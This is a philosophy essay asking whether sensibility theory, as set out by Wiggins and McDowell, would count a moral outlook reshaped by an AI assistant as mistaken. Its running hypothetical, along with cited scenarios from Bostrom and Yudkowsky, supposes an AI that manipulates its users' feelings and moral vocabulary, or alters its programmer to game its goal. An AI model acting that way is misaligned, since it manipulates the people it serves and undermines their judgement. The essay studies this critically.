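# Would sensibility theory condemn moral outlooks reshaped by AI?

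## How could changing people change what is right?

Sensibility theory is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. David Wiggins and John McDowell set it out, chiefly in papers of the 1970s and 1980s. They held that values are real features of things, but that nobody can understand these features apart from the human responses they merit. A sensibility, in this literature, is a settled tendency to respond to certain features of situations with certain feelings and judgements, as a sense of humour is. A moral sensibility includes tendencies such as feeling indignation when someone strong mistreats someone weak.

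Sensibility theory ties value to human responses, which can change. Parents, preachers, novelists and governments have always changed them, mostly slowly and against resistance. An AI system that talks every day with most of humanity might do it within a generation. Such a system could clearly alter what people believe to be right, but whether it could also alter what *is* right depends on what rightness is. If moral facts don't depend on human responses, the people whose beliefs it changed may just be mistaken. If they do, the answer is much less obvious. Wiggins and McDowell did not discuss AI, so applying their theory to such a case extends what they wrote.

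### An AI that has to do what is right

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, supposes that engineers can control a machine far more intelligent than any human and give it whatever final goal they like. He thinks it would be reckless to build in the moral convictions of the day. Sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment, and a hundred and fifty years before he wrote, law and custom in the American South supported slavery. People today very probably have moral blind spots too, and a machine with a fixed moral code would make them permanent.

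Bostrom considers goals whose content the AI's builders leave open. With one of these, which he calls "moral rightness", the AI aims to do what is morally right, and its builders rely on its superior intelligence to work out which actions those are. He adds that if the AI judges it likely enough that there are no suitable non-relative truths about rightness, it should instead pursue what humanity would wish for after learning and thinking more, or else shut itself down.

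Bostrom's main fear about the proposal is that doing what is morally right might be ruinous for humanity. If the right act were always the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the reachable universe into machinery for producing pleasure, and humanity would die in the process. Haggstrom (2014) discusses the same scenario in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, and adds that he is inclined to think no objective morality exists. In both discussions, rightness is something the AI would either discover or find not to exist. A further possibility is that the AI discovers what rightness is and also finds that it can change what is right.

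In his 2008 essay *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the goal "Do what I want", built so that it scores highly whenever its programmer strongly wants something and there is plenty of it. If the programmer starts with a weak desire for something scarce, the easiest way for the AI to score highly is to alter him until he strongly wants something abundant and stable, such as iron atoms, and then supply it. Yudkowsky doubts that any fix will work. If the AI may not modify the programmer at all, it cannot talk to him, since talking to people modifies them. If its builders forbid particular methods, it has an incentive to look for methods they did not think of.

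Wanting something does not make it right, so an AI that aims at what is right should avoid this problem, except to the extent that changing people can change what is right as well as what they want.

### The dispositional account

On one well-known family of views, value closely resembles properties like colour. A tennis ball is round whatever anyone's eyes are like, but its colour seems to depend on observers. On a simple view, to be yellow just is to have the power to look yellow to normal human observers in standard conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* applies the same pattern to value, with humour as the example. A simple dispositionalist takes the funny to be whatever amuses normal humans in standard conditions.

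A dispositional account of value is the general form of this idea: a thing has a value if and only if specified people would respond to it in a specified way under specified conditions. For moral wrongness it can be written as a biconditional, a claim that two things always go together, with three blanks:

> An act *x* is wrong **if and only if** people *P* would respond to *x* with response *R* in conditions *C*.

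The standard discussion is the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). In his contribution, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), Lewis gives a version of the schema for value in general, on which values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. He says a full theory must specify the favourable attitude, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. It must also specify whether the equivalence holds only as things actually are or in every possible situation.

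Each of the blanks is hard to fill. "We", for example, may not all respond alike. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) treats this as a recurring problem for the whole family of such theories. If a value is whatever draws a certain response from us, it is unclear what to conclude when something draws that response from only some of us.

Philosophers tolerate such difficulties because the account might solve an old puzzle, which Michael Smith sets out at the start of the symposium. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, and they also seem to motivate people to act, at least when people are rational. Yet on a view that goes back to Hume, beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If the belief that an act is right is a belief about what one would desire under suitable conditions, it is easier to explain how that belief could motivate someone.

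Lewis admits that his theory makes value depend on our psychology. He writes that it does not deny that there are truths about value, or make our opinions about value automatically true. It also does not quite imply that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, though he concedes that it "comes too close for comfort".

### Two dates, one act

In a hypothetical case, nine in ten adults in 2030 feel indignation when they learn that someone has abandoned a frail parent who cannot manage alone. Nearly everyone uses the same AI assistant. Over the following years, the assistant weakens this feeling in its users, and by 2050 only one adult in ten feels any indignation. Only people's feelings have changed, since frail parents are as helpless as they were in 2030 and people know this.

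The most straightforward way to fill in the blanks is to let *P* be most adults alive at the time of the act, *R* be indignation, and *C* be the ordinary conditions in which people hear about what others have done.

1. By the biconditional, an act of abandonment is wrong if and only if more than half of the adults alive at the time would feel indignation on hearing of it.
2. In 2030 the share is 90 per cent, so a daughter who abandons her father in 2030 acts wrongly.
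3. In 2050 the share is 10 per cent, so a daughter who does exactly the same thing to a father in exactly the same state does not act wrongly.
4. The two acts differ in nothing except the feelings of the surrounding population, and the assistant produced that difference. By working on people's feelings, it brought it about that abandoning a frail parent is no longer wrong.

The third step is the one we would want to reject, but anyone who accepts the biconditional with these fillings must accept that step too. On this account, there is no further fact for people in 2050 to be wrong about, so it would be a misreading to reply that they merely *think* abandonment is acceptable.

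The account does allow one complaint against the assistant. Perhaps most people in 2030 would feel indignant at having their feelings changed, and if so, the assistant acts wrongly when it begins. But this offers little protection, because that indignation is another disposition of the same kind as those the assistant changes. An assistant could remove it by first getting people used to having their feelings changed.

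Suppose the AI whose goal is to do what is right has concluded that the simple dispositional account is true, and it looks after a society where many people abandon their parents. It can persuade them to stop, or arrange care, which is slow and expensive. Or it can change people's attitudes so that nobody minds. On that account, either approach leaves less wrongdoing than there was at the start. Bostrom's safety clause may not help, because it applies when there are no suitable non-relative truths about rightness, and this AI could claim to have found some, since the biconditional gives everybody the same answer in any given year. Bostrom does not discuss this case. A builder could write a stricter clause, but she would have to know that it was needed.

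Yudkowsky describes two calculators in a comparison that fits this AI well. Given 2 + 3, the first works out the sum, while the second works out what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. People who wonder whether they may leave a frail father on his own think they are like the first calculator, but the simple dispositional account implies that humanity as a whole is like the second.

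### What ideal conditions add

Few philosophers defend this crude version of the account. Most fill the third blank with a stricter condition, counting only the responses people would have if they were fully informed and calm. Ideal observer theories, which Bostrom mentions among the forerunners of his own proposals, go further. They define "right" by the judgements of someone who knows every non-moral fact, reasons clearly, and is impartial and free of bias.

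The conditions of full information and calm can change what the account counts as wrong. Suppose the assistant had changed people's feelings by deceiving them, say, by convincing them that abandoned parents are soon taken in by excellent public homes. Full information would remove the false belief, the indignation would presumably return, and the account would make abandonment wrong in 2050 after all. Calm would similarly restore sympathy that panic, exhaustion or anger at the old had temporarily pushed aside.

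In the running example, though, no false belief or passing mood explains the lack of indignation. A fully informed adult of 2050 knows how cold the flat is and how long the old man waited by the telephone. She considers it all calmly and feels nothing in particular. Impartiality does not restore the indignation either, because she is just as unmoved when the parent is her own. Information and calm improve what goes into a sensibility and the state in which it operates, but they don't change the sensibility itself, which is what the assistant changed.

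The exchange that prompted Yudkowsky's essay concerned the same point. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarized Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because a programmer who has come to want iron atoms will go on wanting them however much he learns about iron.

Smith proposes a stronger idealisation, on which an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. One example he gives is a principle of limited altruism, which says that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least other things being equal. If that principle is valid, an adult of 2050 who sees the suffering and has no wish to relieve it is failing to reason as she should, and her lack of feeling does not change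 what is right. This version of the account does escape the example, but it makes what is right depend on whether the principle is valid, and very little on the feelings people happen to have. Smith grants that if there are no such principles, all judgements that something is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise what we mean by "right". Someone who doubts that reason alone can require anyone to care about the old is therefore left with the simpler versions of the account.

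### Fixing the responses

The usual repair works on the first blank instead. Rigidification means fixing the account to the responses people actually have, so that later or merely imagined changes in response do not change the value. The word "actual" does the fixing:

> An act *x* is wrong if and only if people *as they actually are* would have response *R* to *x* in conditions *C*.

Philosophers developed the device for imagined cases, such as a world in which nobody has ever minded when people abandon their parents. Under the unmodified account, abandonment is not wrong there. Under the rigidified account, we judge that world by the feelings we have in this one. Abandonment makes us indignant, so it is wrong there even though none of the inhabitants objects. Smith finds this move unsatisfying because the inhabitants could likewise judge our world by their feelings.

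In the running example, the people of 2050 live in the same world as the people of 2030, so they are actual people too, unlike the inhabitants of purely imagined worlds. The word "actual" therefore doesn't settle which population is meant. A rigidified account must also specify a date, and its verdict depends on which one it specifies.

| Whose responses count | Abandonment in 2030 | Abandonment in 2050 |
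|---|---|---|
| Those of people alive at the time of the act (no rigidification) | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Those of people in 2030, for acts at any time | Wrong | Wrong |
| Those of people in 2050, for acts at any time | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The bottom row is alarming. If people in 2050 rigidify to *their* actual responses, the assistant's influence also changes which past actions were wrong, and the daughter who left her father in 2030 did nothing wrong either. Anyone who defends the middle row needs a better reason for preferring the responses of 2030 than happening to live then.

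Readers of Yudkowsky's essay ran into this difficulty. Ord asked whether a judgement about what someone should do needs a time index, in case the person's preferences change later. Another reader asked whether an AI built to serve humanity's values should read them once, when it is first switched on, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes. Continual recalibration returns the AI to the top row of the table. Reading the values once protects frail parents from the assistant, but it also preserves whatever is wrong with that year's moral outlook, which Bostrom wanted to avoid. A third commenter gave the example of a time traveller from 1800 who had resolved never to listen to the moral arguments of people with different values, and so would have refused to hear the case against slavery.

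### A response that is called for

All these versions assume that wrongness corresponds to the responses people *would have*, whoever the people are and however good the conditions. One can drop this assumption and still tie value to human feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy again uses humour to explain the alternative. Even normal people in standard conditions can laugh at something that is not funny. To call a joke funny is to endorse amusement at it, not to predict that an audience will laugh. On this view, a joke is funny if it merits amusement, and merely causing amusement is not enough.

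Smith illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. The citizens of Leningrad fought for their city through a siege because they loved it. They could admit without embarrassment that they would have loved Berlin had they grown up there, since nobody who loves one city is making a mistake about the other. People who fight for justice, by contrast, suppose that it deserves their devotion, and they can worry that something else deserves it more. If indignation at the abandonment of parents is like the love of Leningrad, then the assistant has changed what people care about without leading them into a mistake. But if abandonment merits indignation, it still does in 2050, and people then are failing to respond to it as they should.

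The two kinds of view are easy to confuse, and Wiggins's wording does not separate them. In the formula the encyclopedia quotes, a good thing is one that "calls forth or makes appropriate" a sentiment of approval, given how people tend to respond. An AI that can decide what calls forth approval has power over the first of these conditions. It is harder to tell whether the AI would also have power over what makes approval appropriate, because the people judging that in 2050 will use the sensibility the assistant gave them.

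## What does it mean that a value and the response to it come as a pair?

McDowell and Wiggins hold that neither a value nor the response to it can be explained first and then used to explain the other. This is the no-priority view. They therefore reject the view that values are products of people's responses, which would imply that an AI that controlled the responses would control the values. They also reject the view that values come first and responses only register them, which would imply that an AI could only make people better or worse at noticing values. McDowell's argument for the no-priority view depends on what it is to find something funny.

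### Neither parent nor child

Hume thought that the mind spreads its own feelings over the world and then takes them for features of the things in it. Philosophers call this projection. Disgust is a plausible example. Someone sickened by a rotting fish may suppose that disgustingness is in the fish, as its weight is, and that nausea is a way of detecting it.

In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, a 1987 lecture, McDowell (1988) asks whether moral value arises in the same way. His main opponent is Simon Blackburn, who thinks it does. On Blackburn's view, we react to a world that contains no values, duties or rights, and moral remarks express our attitudes to that world. Blackburn still wants to call some of these remarks true, because attitudes come from sensibilities and people can argue about which sensibilities are better. In his terms, a realist thinks the moral features of things are the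 parents of our sentiments, while a follower of Hume thinks they are the children.

McDowell's objection starts from the premise that we can explain a feature as the projection of a response only if we can say what the response is without mentioning the feature. Otherwise the explanation relies on the idea it is supposed to explain. We can probably meet this requirement with disgust, since we can identify nausea as a psychological state without any notion of the nauseating.

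It is harder to explain the funny as a projection. The projected response can't just be an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. It would have to be amusement, and perhaps amusement can only be described as finding something funny. People have to learn to tell amusement apart from the other things that make them laugh, and McDowell suggests that learning this may be the same as coming to find some things funny. If so, there is no earlier, self-contained response to project.

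McDowell says he needn't take a view on whether amusement is like this. If it is, the projective account of the funny has a problem, and Blackburn had not shown otherwise. Blackburn had said only that it is no surprise if our best words for a reaction are the ones we use for the feature, since those words come naturally once we have projected the reaction. McDowell agrees that this could explain why we prefer such words. But if we have no others, nobody can say in any detail what we have projected.

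McDowell argues that Blackburn left out an option. The features and the sentiments might be siblings, in which case nobody can understand either without the other. He credits the thought to Wiggins, who had written that psychological states and their objects are "equal and reciprocal partners". This view does not imply that funniness existed before anyone could laugh. McDowell is as hostile as Blackburn to the kind of realism that adds mysterious extra facts to the world and a special faculty for detecting them.

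McDowell does not discuss whether indignation is more like nausea or more like amusement, but the same test applies. We could try to describe indignation without moral words, as a hot face, a raised voice and an urge to confront someone, but a driver stuck behind a tractor may have all of these. A person's feeling counts as indignation at the daughter because that person takes her to have wronged her frail father by leaving him. If that is correct, an assistant that removes people's indignation calms them down but also removes one of the ways they understand what she did.

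Wiggins separates valuations, such as the judgement that an act was callous, from practical judgements about what to do, such as the judgement that the daughter must go back. In the lecture, McDowell says that he generally has valuations in mind, and he leaves open whether his argument extends to practical judgements, so using it to answer a question about what is *right* goes further than the lecture does.

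### Colour and danger

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell had already compared values with colours. The paper replies to J. L. Mackie, who held that ordinary moral thought mistakenly presents values as part of the world. According to Sasaki's *ジョン・マクダウェル「価値と二次性質」*, a Japanese summary of the paper, McDowell accuses Mackie of confusing two senses of "objective". In the first sense, a property is objective if we can understand it without referring to anyone's experience, as we can with roundness but not with redness. In the second, a property is objective if it is there to be experienced and the person experiencing it isn't making it up. Redness is objective in this second sense, since nobody can decide to see a red thing as green.

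If values are like colours, they can depend on human responses for their intelligibility and still be there for people to get right or wrong. But values differ from colours in the way that matters most for an AI that changes people. A red thing only has to cause a certain experience in normal observers, whereas a cruel act merits a certain response even when nobody responds that way. McDowell (2006) restated this difference in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, describing the responses linked with values as "not merely elicited but merited".

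Millgram shows what would happen without this difference in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, a short objection in verse. Because a thing's colour depends on the responses it produces, a coat of paint can turn a red thing green. So if being good were a power to win the approval of good people, someone with a high-tech paintbrush could make evil deeds good by repainting them. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats value as exactly like colour. But once the view includes merit, the paintbrush changes only how the deed strikes people. The same reply applies to the assistant in the running example, which changes the people looking at the deed rather than the deed itself.

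McDowell's own example is fear. As Sasaki reports, he thinks that when we try to understand our fears, we want an explanation that separates fear of something that merits it from fear that our tendency to be frightened has produced by mistake. Suppose a walker is afraid of a bull in a field and later of a harmless spider in the bath. Her nervous system may respond in much the same way to both, so to see why only her fear of the bull makes sense, we have to look at the bull and the spider. We can't tell whether she is in danger just from whether she is afraid. If someone had sedated her before she crossed the field, she would have felt nothing, but the bull would have been just as dangerous.

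The adults of 2050 are calm about frail parents in roughly the way the sedated walker is calm about the bull. But we can say what makes a bull dangerous (its weight, horns and temper) without mentioning fear, and it is much less clear that we can say what makes an act callous without drawing on anyone's moral responses. McDowell accepts that what merits a moral response is more contestable than what merits fear, and that argument can change the point of view from which people judge such things. He denies that this makes the judgements arbitrary. Sasaki is not fully persuaded, and asks how anyone could tell whether that point of view was itself working properly.

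### How pairs grow

Wiggins reached a similar view from a different starting point, in his 1987 essay "A Sensible Subjectivism?". The crudest form of subjectivism takes "this is good" to mean "I approve of this", which makes it hard to see how two people who disagree are contradicting each other. Okuda's *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」*, a Japanese summary of the essay, gives the formula that Wiggins developed from Hume to replace it. In slightly simpler words:

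> A thing *x* is good **if and only if** *x* makes a certain feeling of approval appropriate.

This formula uses the word "appropriate" where the dispositional schema has blanks for a population and a set of conditions. Hume explained correctness by appealing to a sound judge, someone who is calm, well informed and almost free of prejudice. Okuda reports that Wiggins found this unpromising because it relies on a comparison with the senses. When a man with a cold says that his soup has no taste, everyone knows what is wrong with him, but there is no equally clear list of symptoms for someone who is bad at judging conduct. If a well-informed, level-headed adult in 2050 feels nothing about abandoned parents, there is no obvious defect, comparable to a cold, that would explain the lack of feeling.

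Wiggins therefore goes back to the ordinary idea that a good judge is someone who tends to get things right. So we can't identify the good judges first and then infer the values from their reactions. For example, we have to think about how parents should be treated to find out who judges such questions well.

Wiggins centres his account on what he calls property–response pairs, such as the funny and amusement, rather than on judges. The response helps people pick out the property, and attention to the property refines the response. The word "patronising" illustrates this, though the example isn't his. People may at first feel only a vague irritation at a certain kind of praise. Once they have a word for what irritates them, they begin to notice it in remarks they had missed, including some of their own. They also learn to tell it apart from plain kindness, which then irritates them less.

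According to Okuda, Wiggins makes three claims about pairs of this kind. First, once a pair is established, people can correct a response by asking whether what the property requires is really there. A surgeon who resents a stranger for explaining the appendix to him may stop resenting her when he learns that she didn't know he was a surgeon. Second, it follows that a response can occur regularly, and by no accident, without the property being present. Third, people can also start from the response, asking what resentment of this sort is properly about and working out from the answer what a remark must be like to count as patronising. Wiggins thinks that this leaves room for endless dispute about what is patronising or cruel without implying that the two sides are using the word in different senses.

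An AI could interfere with either half of a pair. In the running example, it weakens the response. Alternatively, it could avoid the word "abandon" and describe what the daughter did as "stepping back", until its users no longer noticed that a helpless man had nobody to look after him. They would still be capable of indignation, but they would rarely see anything to be indignant about.

### Is the circle too small?

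Wiggins's formula explains goodness by saying that approval is appropriate. If someone then asks when approval is appropriate, the natural answer is when the thing is good. Rossi and Tappolet defend the same kind of equivalence in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, and they admit that it might seem to draw "nothing but an uninterestingly little circle". Suppose we want to know whether it is wrong to abandon a frail parent. We can answer that it is wrong when indignation is appropriate, but if indignation is appropriate when the act is wrong, we still don't know whether abandoning the parent is wrong.

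In *Priorities*, a commentary on Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism*, Yao (2024) says that writers in the literature the book belongs to tend to dismiss no-priority views for this reason and give little attention to McDowell's arguments for them.

Wiggins replies that he was never offering a definition. As Okuda explains, he calls the circle benign because he isn't trying to translate value words into words of some other kind. In a passage that Rossi and Tappolet quote, he says that he wants to throw light on what value is by "displaying its actual involvement with the sentiments". The equivalence can be informative even if it is useless as a definition. Rossi and Tappolet add that it shows something about how we find out about values. When we wonder whether something is shameful, we have nothing more basic to go on than our responses of shame.

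This seems to me enough to answer the charge of bad definition, though it means the formula can't settle a case by itself. Under the simple dispositional account, the percentages alone settled the verdict on 2050, but to apply Wiggins's formula someone has to judge whether the old man's situation calls for indignation. This is a strength in the running example, because an assistant can change the percentages.

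The worry also has a more troublesome version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* points out that a shape is circular if and only if perfect trackers of circularity, in perfect conditions for tracking it, would believe that it is circular. This is true, but it doesn't show that circles have anything to do with us. If an "appropriate" response is just whatever response someone who got things right would have, then Wiggins's formula may likewise fail to show that values have anything to do with our feelings.

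I think the best reply goes back to McDowell's argument about amusement. The equivalence adds nothing to an account of circles, since we can say what a circle is without mentioning trackers, as a figure whose every point is the same distance from the centre. If we can't say what the funny is without mentioning amusement, the equivalence does add something to an account of the funny. We then have to settle case by case whether a value depends on a response in this way, and even the standard cases are disputed. D'Arms and Jacobson claim that nobody can state what makes fear, pride or amusement fitting in terms independent of those responses. Berker (2025) challenges that claim in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*.

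One way to avoid the circle is to start with the feelings, which is roughly what D'Arms and Jacobson do. On Yao's account of their book, they begin with a set of "natural" emotions, which psychologists can identify empirically and nearly all humans have. Each involves appraising its object in a certain way; anger, for example, involves appraising something as an offence. This appraisal is supposed to be settled before any ethical reflection, and we then use moral argument to decide what really counts as an offence.

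They also think that if a concern can only be eliminated by extraordinary means, such as totalitarian indoctrination, this supports the claim that it gives people genuine reasons. The argument seems to support concern for frail parents, at least if a universal AI assistant would need years to stop people from caring about them. Yao objects that it moves too quickly from what we find it hard to stop caring about to what we have reason to care about. Someone who sincerely wonders whether she is justified in caring about something isn't helped by learning that she can't stop. AI makes this kind of support look even weaker, because if assistants become good enough at changing feelings, eliminating a deep concern may no longer take extraordinary means. The evidence for the concern would then disappear just when people needed it.

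Yao also doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson have escaped the circle. In one of their examples, Ben is ashamed of his parents because they were impoverished immigrants, and his friend Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason, because it has no bearing on whether his shame is accurate. Yao thinks Beth may be offering Ben a familiar ethical outlook, on which people's self-esteem should depend only on what they are responsible for. His shame misrepresents his situation on that outlook, so ruling out Beth's reason would then require taking a side in ethics. *The alchemists* (2025), another commentary on the book, doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in facts about human sentiments and also treat those values as fundamental.

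Yao and her opponents do agree that a feeling's bad consequences don't show that it is out of place. The assistant could truthfully tell its users that indignation is tiring and seldom does old people any good. This might give them a reason to want to be rid of it, but it would not show whether the daughter's conduct merits indignation.

### Is merit a disposition or a norm?

The account so far relies on the idea of merit, which needs explaining. To say that an act merits indignation could mean that it has the power to produce indignation in suitable people, or that people *ought* to respond to it with indignation, whether or not anyone would. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* makes a similar distinction between two forms of the no-priority view. On one, a value is a disposition to elicit a certain response. On the other, the object merits the response, and we explain the response as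 a case of things being as they rationally ought to be.

Mackie found objective values "queer" because they would have to be facts with a built-in connection to motivation. López de Sa (2006) argues in *Values vs. secondary qualities* that, on one interpretation, McDowell vindicates realism about values but fails to answer Mackie, while on another he answers Mackie but puts realism in danger.

The dilemma depends on rigidification. If we rigidify, values stay the same even in an imagined world where people feel quite differently, which is what a realist wants. But the people in that world may have no desire for what is good, so it isn't a necessary truth that good things attract us, and the connection Mackie described is lost. Without rigidification, the connection is restored, but values vary with people's feelings, and López de Sa thinks that relativism follows.

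McDowell chooses the rigid version and argues that it can answer Mackie. He says Mackie's target was the idea that a good thing would attract anyone who *recognised* that it was good, aside from weakness of will and the like, not the idea that it would attract just anybody. People who can't recognise a value are therefore no counterexample. When we speak of people "as we are", we have to include whatever capacities let us respond to values for reasons. An imagined world where we lack those capacities no more threatens the reality of values than a world of colour-blind people threatens the reality of colour.

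McDowell is therefore willing to say that values are dispositions to elicit responses, provided that they do so through reason. A valuable thing must elicit desire because someone recognises that it calls for desire. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, describes this as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. Merit is a norm, and we need it to say which dispositions matter. If a drug made everyone indignant at the sight of a teapot, teapots would be reliably disposed to elicit indignation without meriting it.

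McDowell also denies that persistent moral disagreement implies relativism. One person in a moral dispute may be right without the other being to blame, since someone may be unable, through no fault of her own, to feel the force of a good argument. An adult of 2050 whom the assistant has influenced since childhood might be in this position. We can think she is wrong about frail parents without thinking she is wicked, and her failure to be persuaded isn't evidence that there is no right answer.

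I think this meets the dilemma for imagined worlds, but the running example is more awkward because the people of 2030 and the people of 2050 are all actual. We would like to say that the later population has lost a capacity, but they can answer that they have lost a weakness, and that people in 2030 got upset over something that didn't call for it. We can't tell from the phrase "as we are" which description is correct. McDowell would not want the phrase to settle this, since he insists that our thinking about value is "a work in progress" and that the rigid version must not imply that we already have everything right.

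### Nine people in ten

If everyone came to prefer the same flavour of ice cream, we would not conclude that they had discovered a truth about ice cream. McDowell uses this case to illustrate sensibilities converging by mere coincidence. Sensibility theory has to explain why moral agreement is ever more than coincidence.

Wiggins distinguishes agreement in opinion from agreement in susceptibility. Two friends with the same sense of humour may disagree about a particular film. They share a readiness to be amused by funny things, which allows them to argue about the film and sometimes to change each other's minds. An audience whose members had all simply learned to say that the film was funny would agree in opinion but lack this shared readiness. Okuda reports that the shared susceptibility is what matters for Wiggins. On this view, a thing is really funny so far as it both amuses people who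 are susceptible to the funny and makes their amusement appropriate. Wiggins warns that this is different from saying that a thing is funny because people agree that it is.

Wiggins took the same position in later work. *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'* quotes a 2006 passage in which he considers the saying that man is the measure of all things. He replies that even if morality is a human invention, it does not follow that we can settle what to say about a particular act by stipulation, or that one invented ethos is as good as another.

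A survey in 2050 might find that nine adults in ten see nothing wrong with leaving a frail parent alone. On Wiggins's view, this agreement in opinion doesn't make the opinion true. But the assistant has also reduced people's susceptibility to indignation, and Wiggins relies on agreement in susceptibility. In this example, most people in 2050 are therefore badly placed to judge, much as people who have never found anything funny are badly placed to judge a comedy. The one adult in ten who still feels indignation may be better placed, but is right only if the indignation is appropriate. The same is true of the nine in ten who felt it in 2030, because being in the majority doesn't show that they were right, any more than it does for the indifferent majority in 2050.

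A more capable assistant might replace the lost indignation with another response. Imagine that over the same twenty years it teaches people to feel contempt for parents who ask for help, and to call what they despise "clinging". These people have their own property–response pair. They tend to respond alike, they correct one another's mistakes about who is clinging and who is merely ill, and nobody can accuse them of feeling nothing. Their agreement doesn't settle whether an old man who phones his daughter because he can't get out of his chair merits contempt.

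## How can a moral sensibility be criticised from inside?

Someone in 2030 who objected to the outlook of 2050 could not refute it by counting heads, since being in the majority doesn't make people right. Wiggins and McDowell don't offer her a standard from outside moral thought either. They leave her with internal criticism, which means assessing a moral response or concept by means of other moral concepts and reasons. Neither of them drew up a list of the standards this involves, but their papers contain at least five, and each can serve as a test of an outlook:

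1. Is the outlook consistent?
2. Do its concepts and verdicts survive when people examine them with the help of other moral concepts?
3. Can the people who hold it tell changes of mind brought about by reasons from changes brought about by manipulation, and which kind of change produced the outlook?
4. When people respond to something, is the feature that their response answers to really there?
5. When people agree on a moral claim, does the explanation of their agreement show that there was nothing else to think?

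The tests of consistency, other concepts and manipulation come from McDowell's lecture on projection, and the remaining two come from Wiggins. Neither McDowell nor Wiggins applied these tests to people whose moral outlook had been changed by AI, so any verdict on the people of 2050 extends their work.

### Consistency

McDowell mentions consistency as a formal requirement on a sensibility when he describes Blackburn's view. He doesn't dispute the requirement or say what it involves. Presumably an outlook is inconsistent if the people who hold it treat two cases differently and can't name a difference that matters by their own standards.

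Suppose the assistant weakened people's indignation about abandoned parents and changed nothing else. A woman in 2050 is furious with a neighbour who went on holiday and left his dog without water, but the daughter who left her father doesn't bother her. If someone asks what the difference is, she may say that the neighbour chose to have a dog, whereas nobody chooses a father. That is a real answer, but if we owe help only to those we chose to take on, then someone who comes across a lost child on a freezing night is free to walk past him. If she can't accept that, she has to find another difference or admit that she has none.

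The assistant has made her calm about other people's parents and her own, but she might still bitterly resent it if her son left her without food in her old age. She would then think he had wronged her by doing what she thinks the daughter was free to do.

But this woman could become consistent either by starting to mind about the father or by ceasing to mind about the dog, and consistency gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A more thorough assistant would already have removed her concern for the dog and the child, along with her resentment. People who are indifferent to everybody's helplessness, including their own, are consistent, so the outlook of 2050 fails this test only if the assistant changed some of these responses and left others in place.

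### Examining one concept with others

McDowell holds that to show that there are good reasons for a moral stance, we may use any ethical concept that survives critical scrutiny. This scrutiny need only rest on other ethical concepts, so carrying it out "does not involve stepping outside the point of view constituted by an ethical sensibility".

The decline of duelling shows how this might work, though the example isn't his. Gentlemen once thought that honour required them to fight anyone who insulted them. A critic could attack this practice without giving up moral thinking, by asking whether it was brave or only vain to risk death over a remark at dinner, and whether it was fair to the man's children. Someone who found these questions hard to answer might keep a concept of honour but stop thinking that it required him to duel.

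McDowell says that no particular verdict would be a "sacrosanct starting-point", so even the verdict of 2030 that abandoning a frail parent is wrong can be questioned. But he denies that we must begin by suspending all our moral judgements at once. We can doubt any of them while relying on others.

To run this test on the outlook of 2050, a critic could ask whether the daughter was ungrateful or callous, instead of whether she acted wrongly. Her father had fed and nursed her for years. He relied on her, and she knew that nobody else would come. If people in 2050 still call a pupil ungrateful for snubbing an old teacher, they will struggle to say why the word doesn't fit the daughter. They could question gratitude itself by arguing that children never ask to be brought up and so owe nothing for it. That is a serious argument, which people in 2030 would have to answer. But it doesn't rebut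 the charge of callousness, since leaving a helpless man alone can be callous whether or not he has ever done anything for you.

People sometimes have a concept and fail to use it where it applies. Bernard Williams, arguing against Wiggins, described boys who set a cat on fire and think this is fun rather than cruel. Cora Diamond replied that such boys may well call a teacher or a film villain cruel, and that people often stop applying a concept when their own conduct is in question. The adults of 2050 may be in the same position. If the assistant did not alter "callous" and similar words, these adults can use the concepts they already have to see what is wrong with their outlook.

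If the assistant changed the vocabulary too, the critic has less to work with, but she may still have an argument. In the version of the example where people despise parents for "clinging", they also correct anyone who accuses a parent of clinging when the parent is merely ill. They therefore accept that need can make it reasonable to ask for help. A man of eighty-nine who is too weak to get out of his chair needs help as badly as a man with a broken hip. To keep despising only the weak man, they would have to explain why the cause of his need matters.

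### Reasons and manipulation

McDowell's interest in manipulation comes from a worry about truth. Anybody can put "it is true that" in front of a sentence they are willing to affirm. People in 2050 could say it is true that the daughter did nothing wrong and mean only that they don't object. McDowell thinks a more serious notion of truth has to be earned. He agrees with Blackburn that intuitionists, who say we detect moral facts by a special faculty, have not earned it, because they compare the faculty to the senses but cannot explain how it works.

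He takes his own account of what earning truth involves from a challenge in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had described moral language in a way that left no substantial difference between giving people reasons to change their minds on a moral question and manipulating them. MacIntyre thought that this was a mistake about moral language as such, but that it had come to be true of the moral language modern people actually have. McDowell does not say whether MacIntyre is right about this. He argues that a good deal depends on it:

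1. If there are truths in ethics, there must be better and worse ways of thinking about ethical questions, and what makes some of them better must have to do with reasons.
2. If giving reasons doesn't differ from manipulating people, no way of thinking is better in this sense. There are only the attitudes that people happen to have and the power that some people have to shift them.
3. So ethics can contain truths, in any serious sense, only if giving reasons differs from manipulating people.

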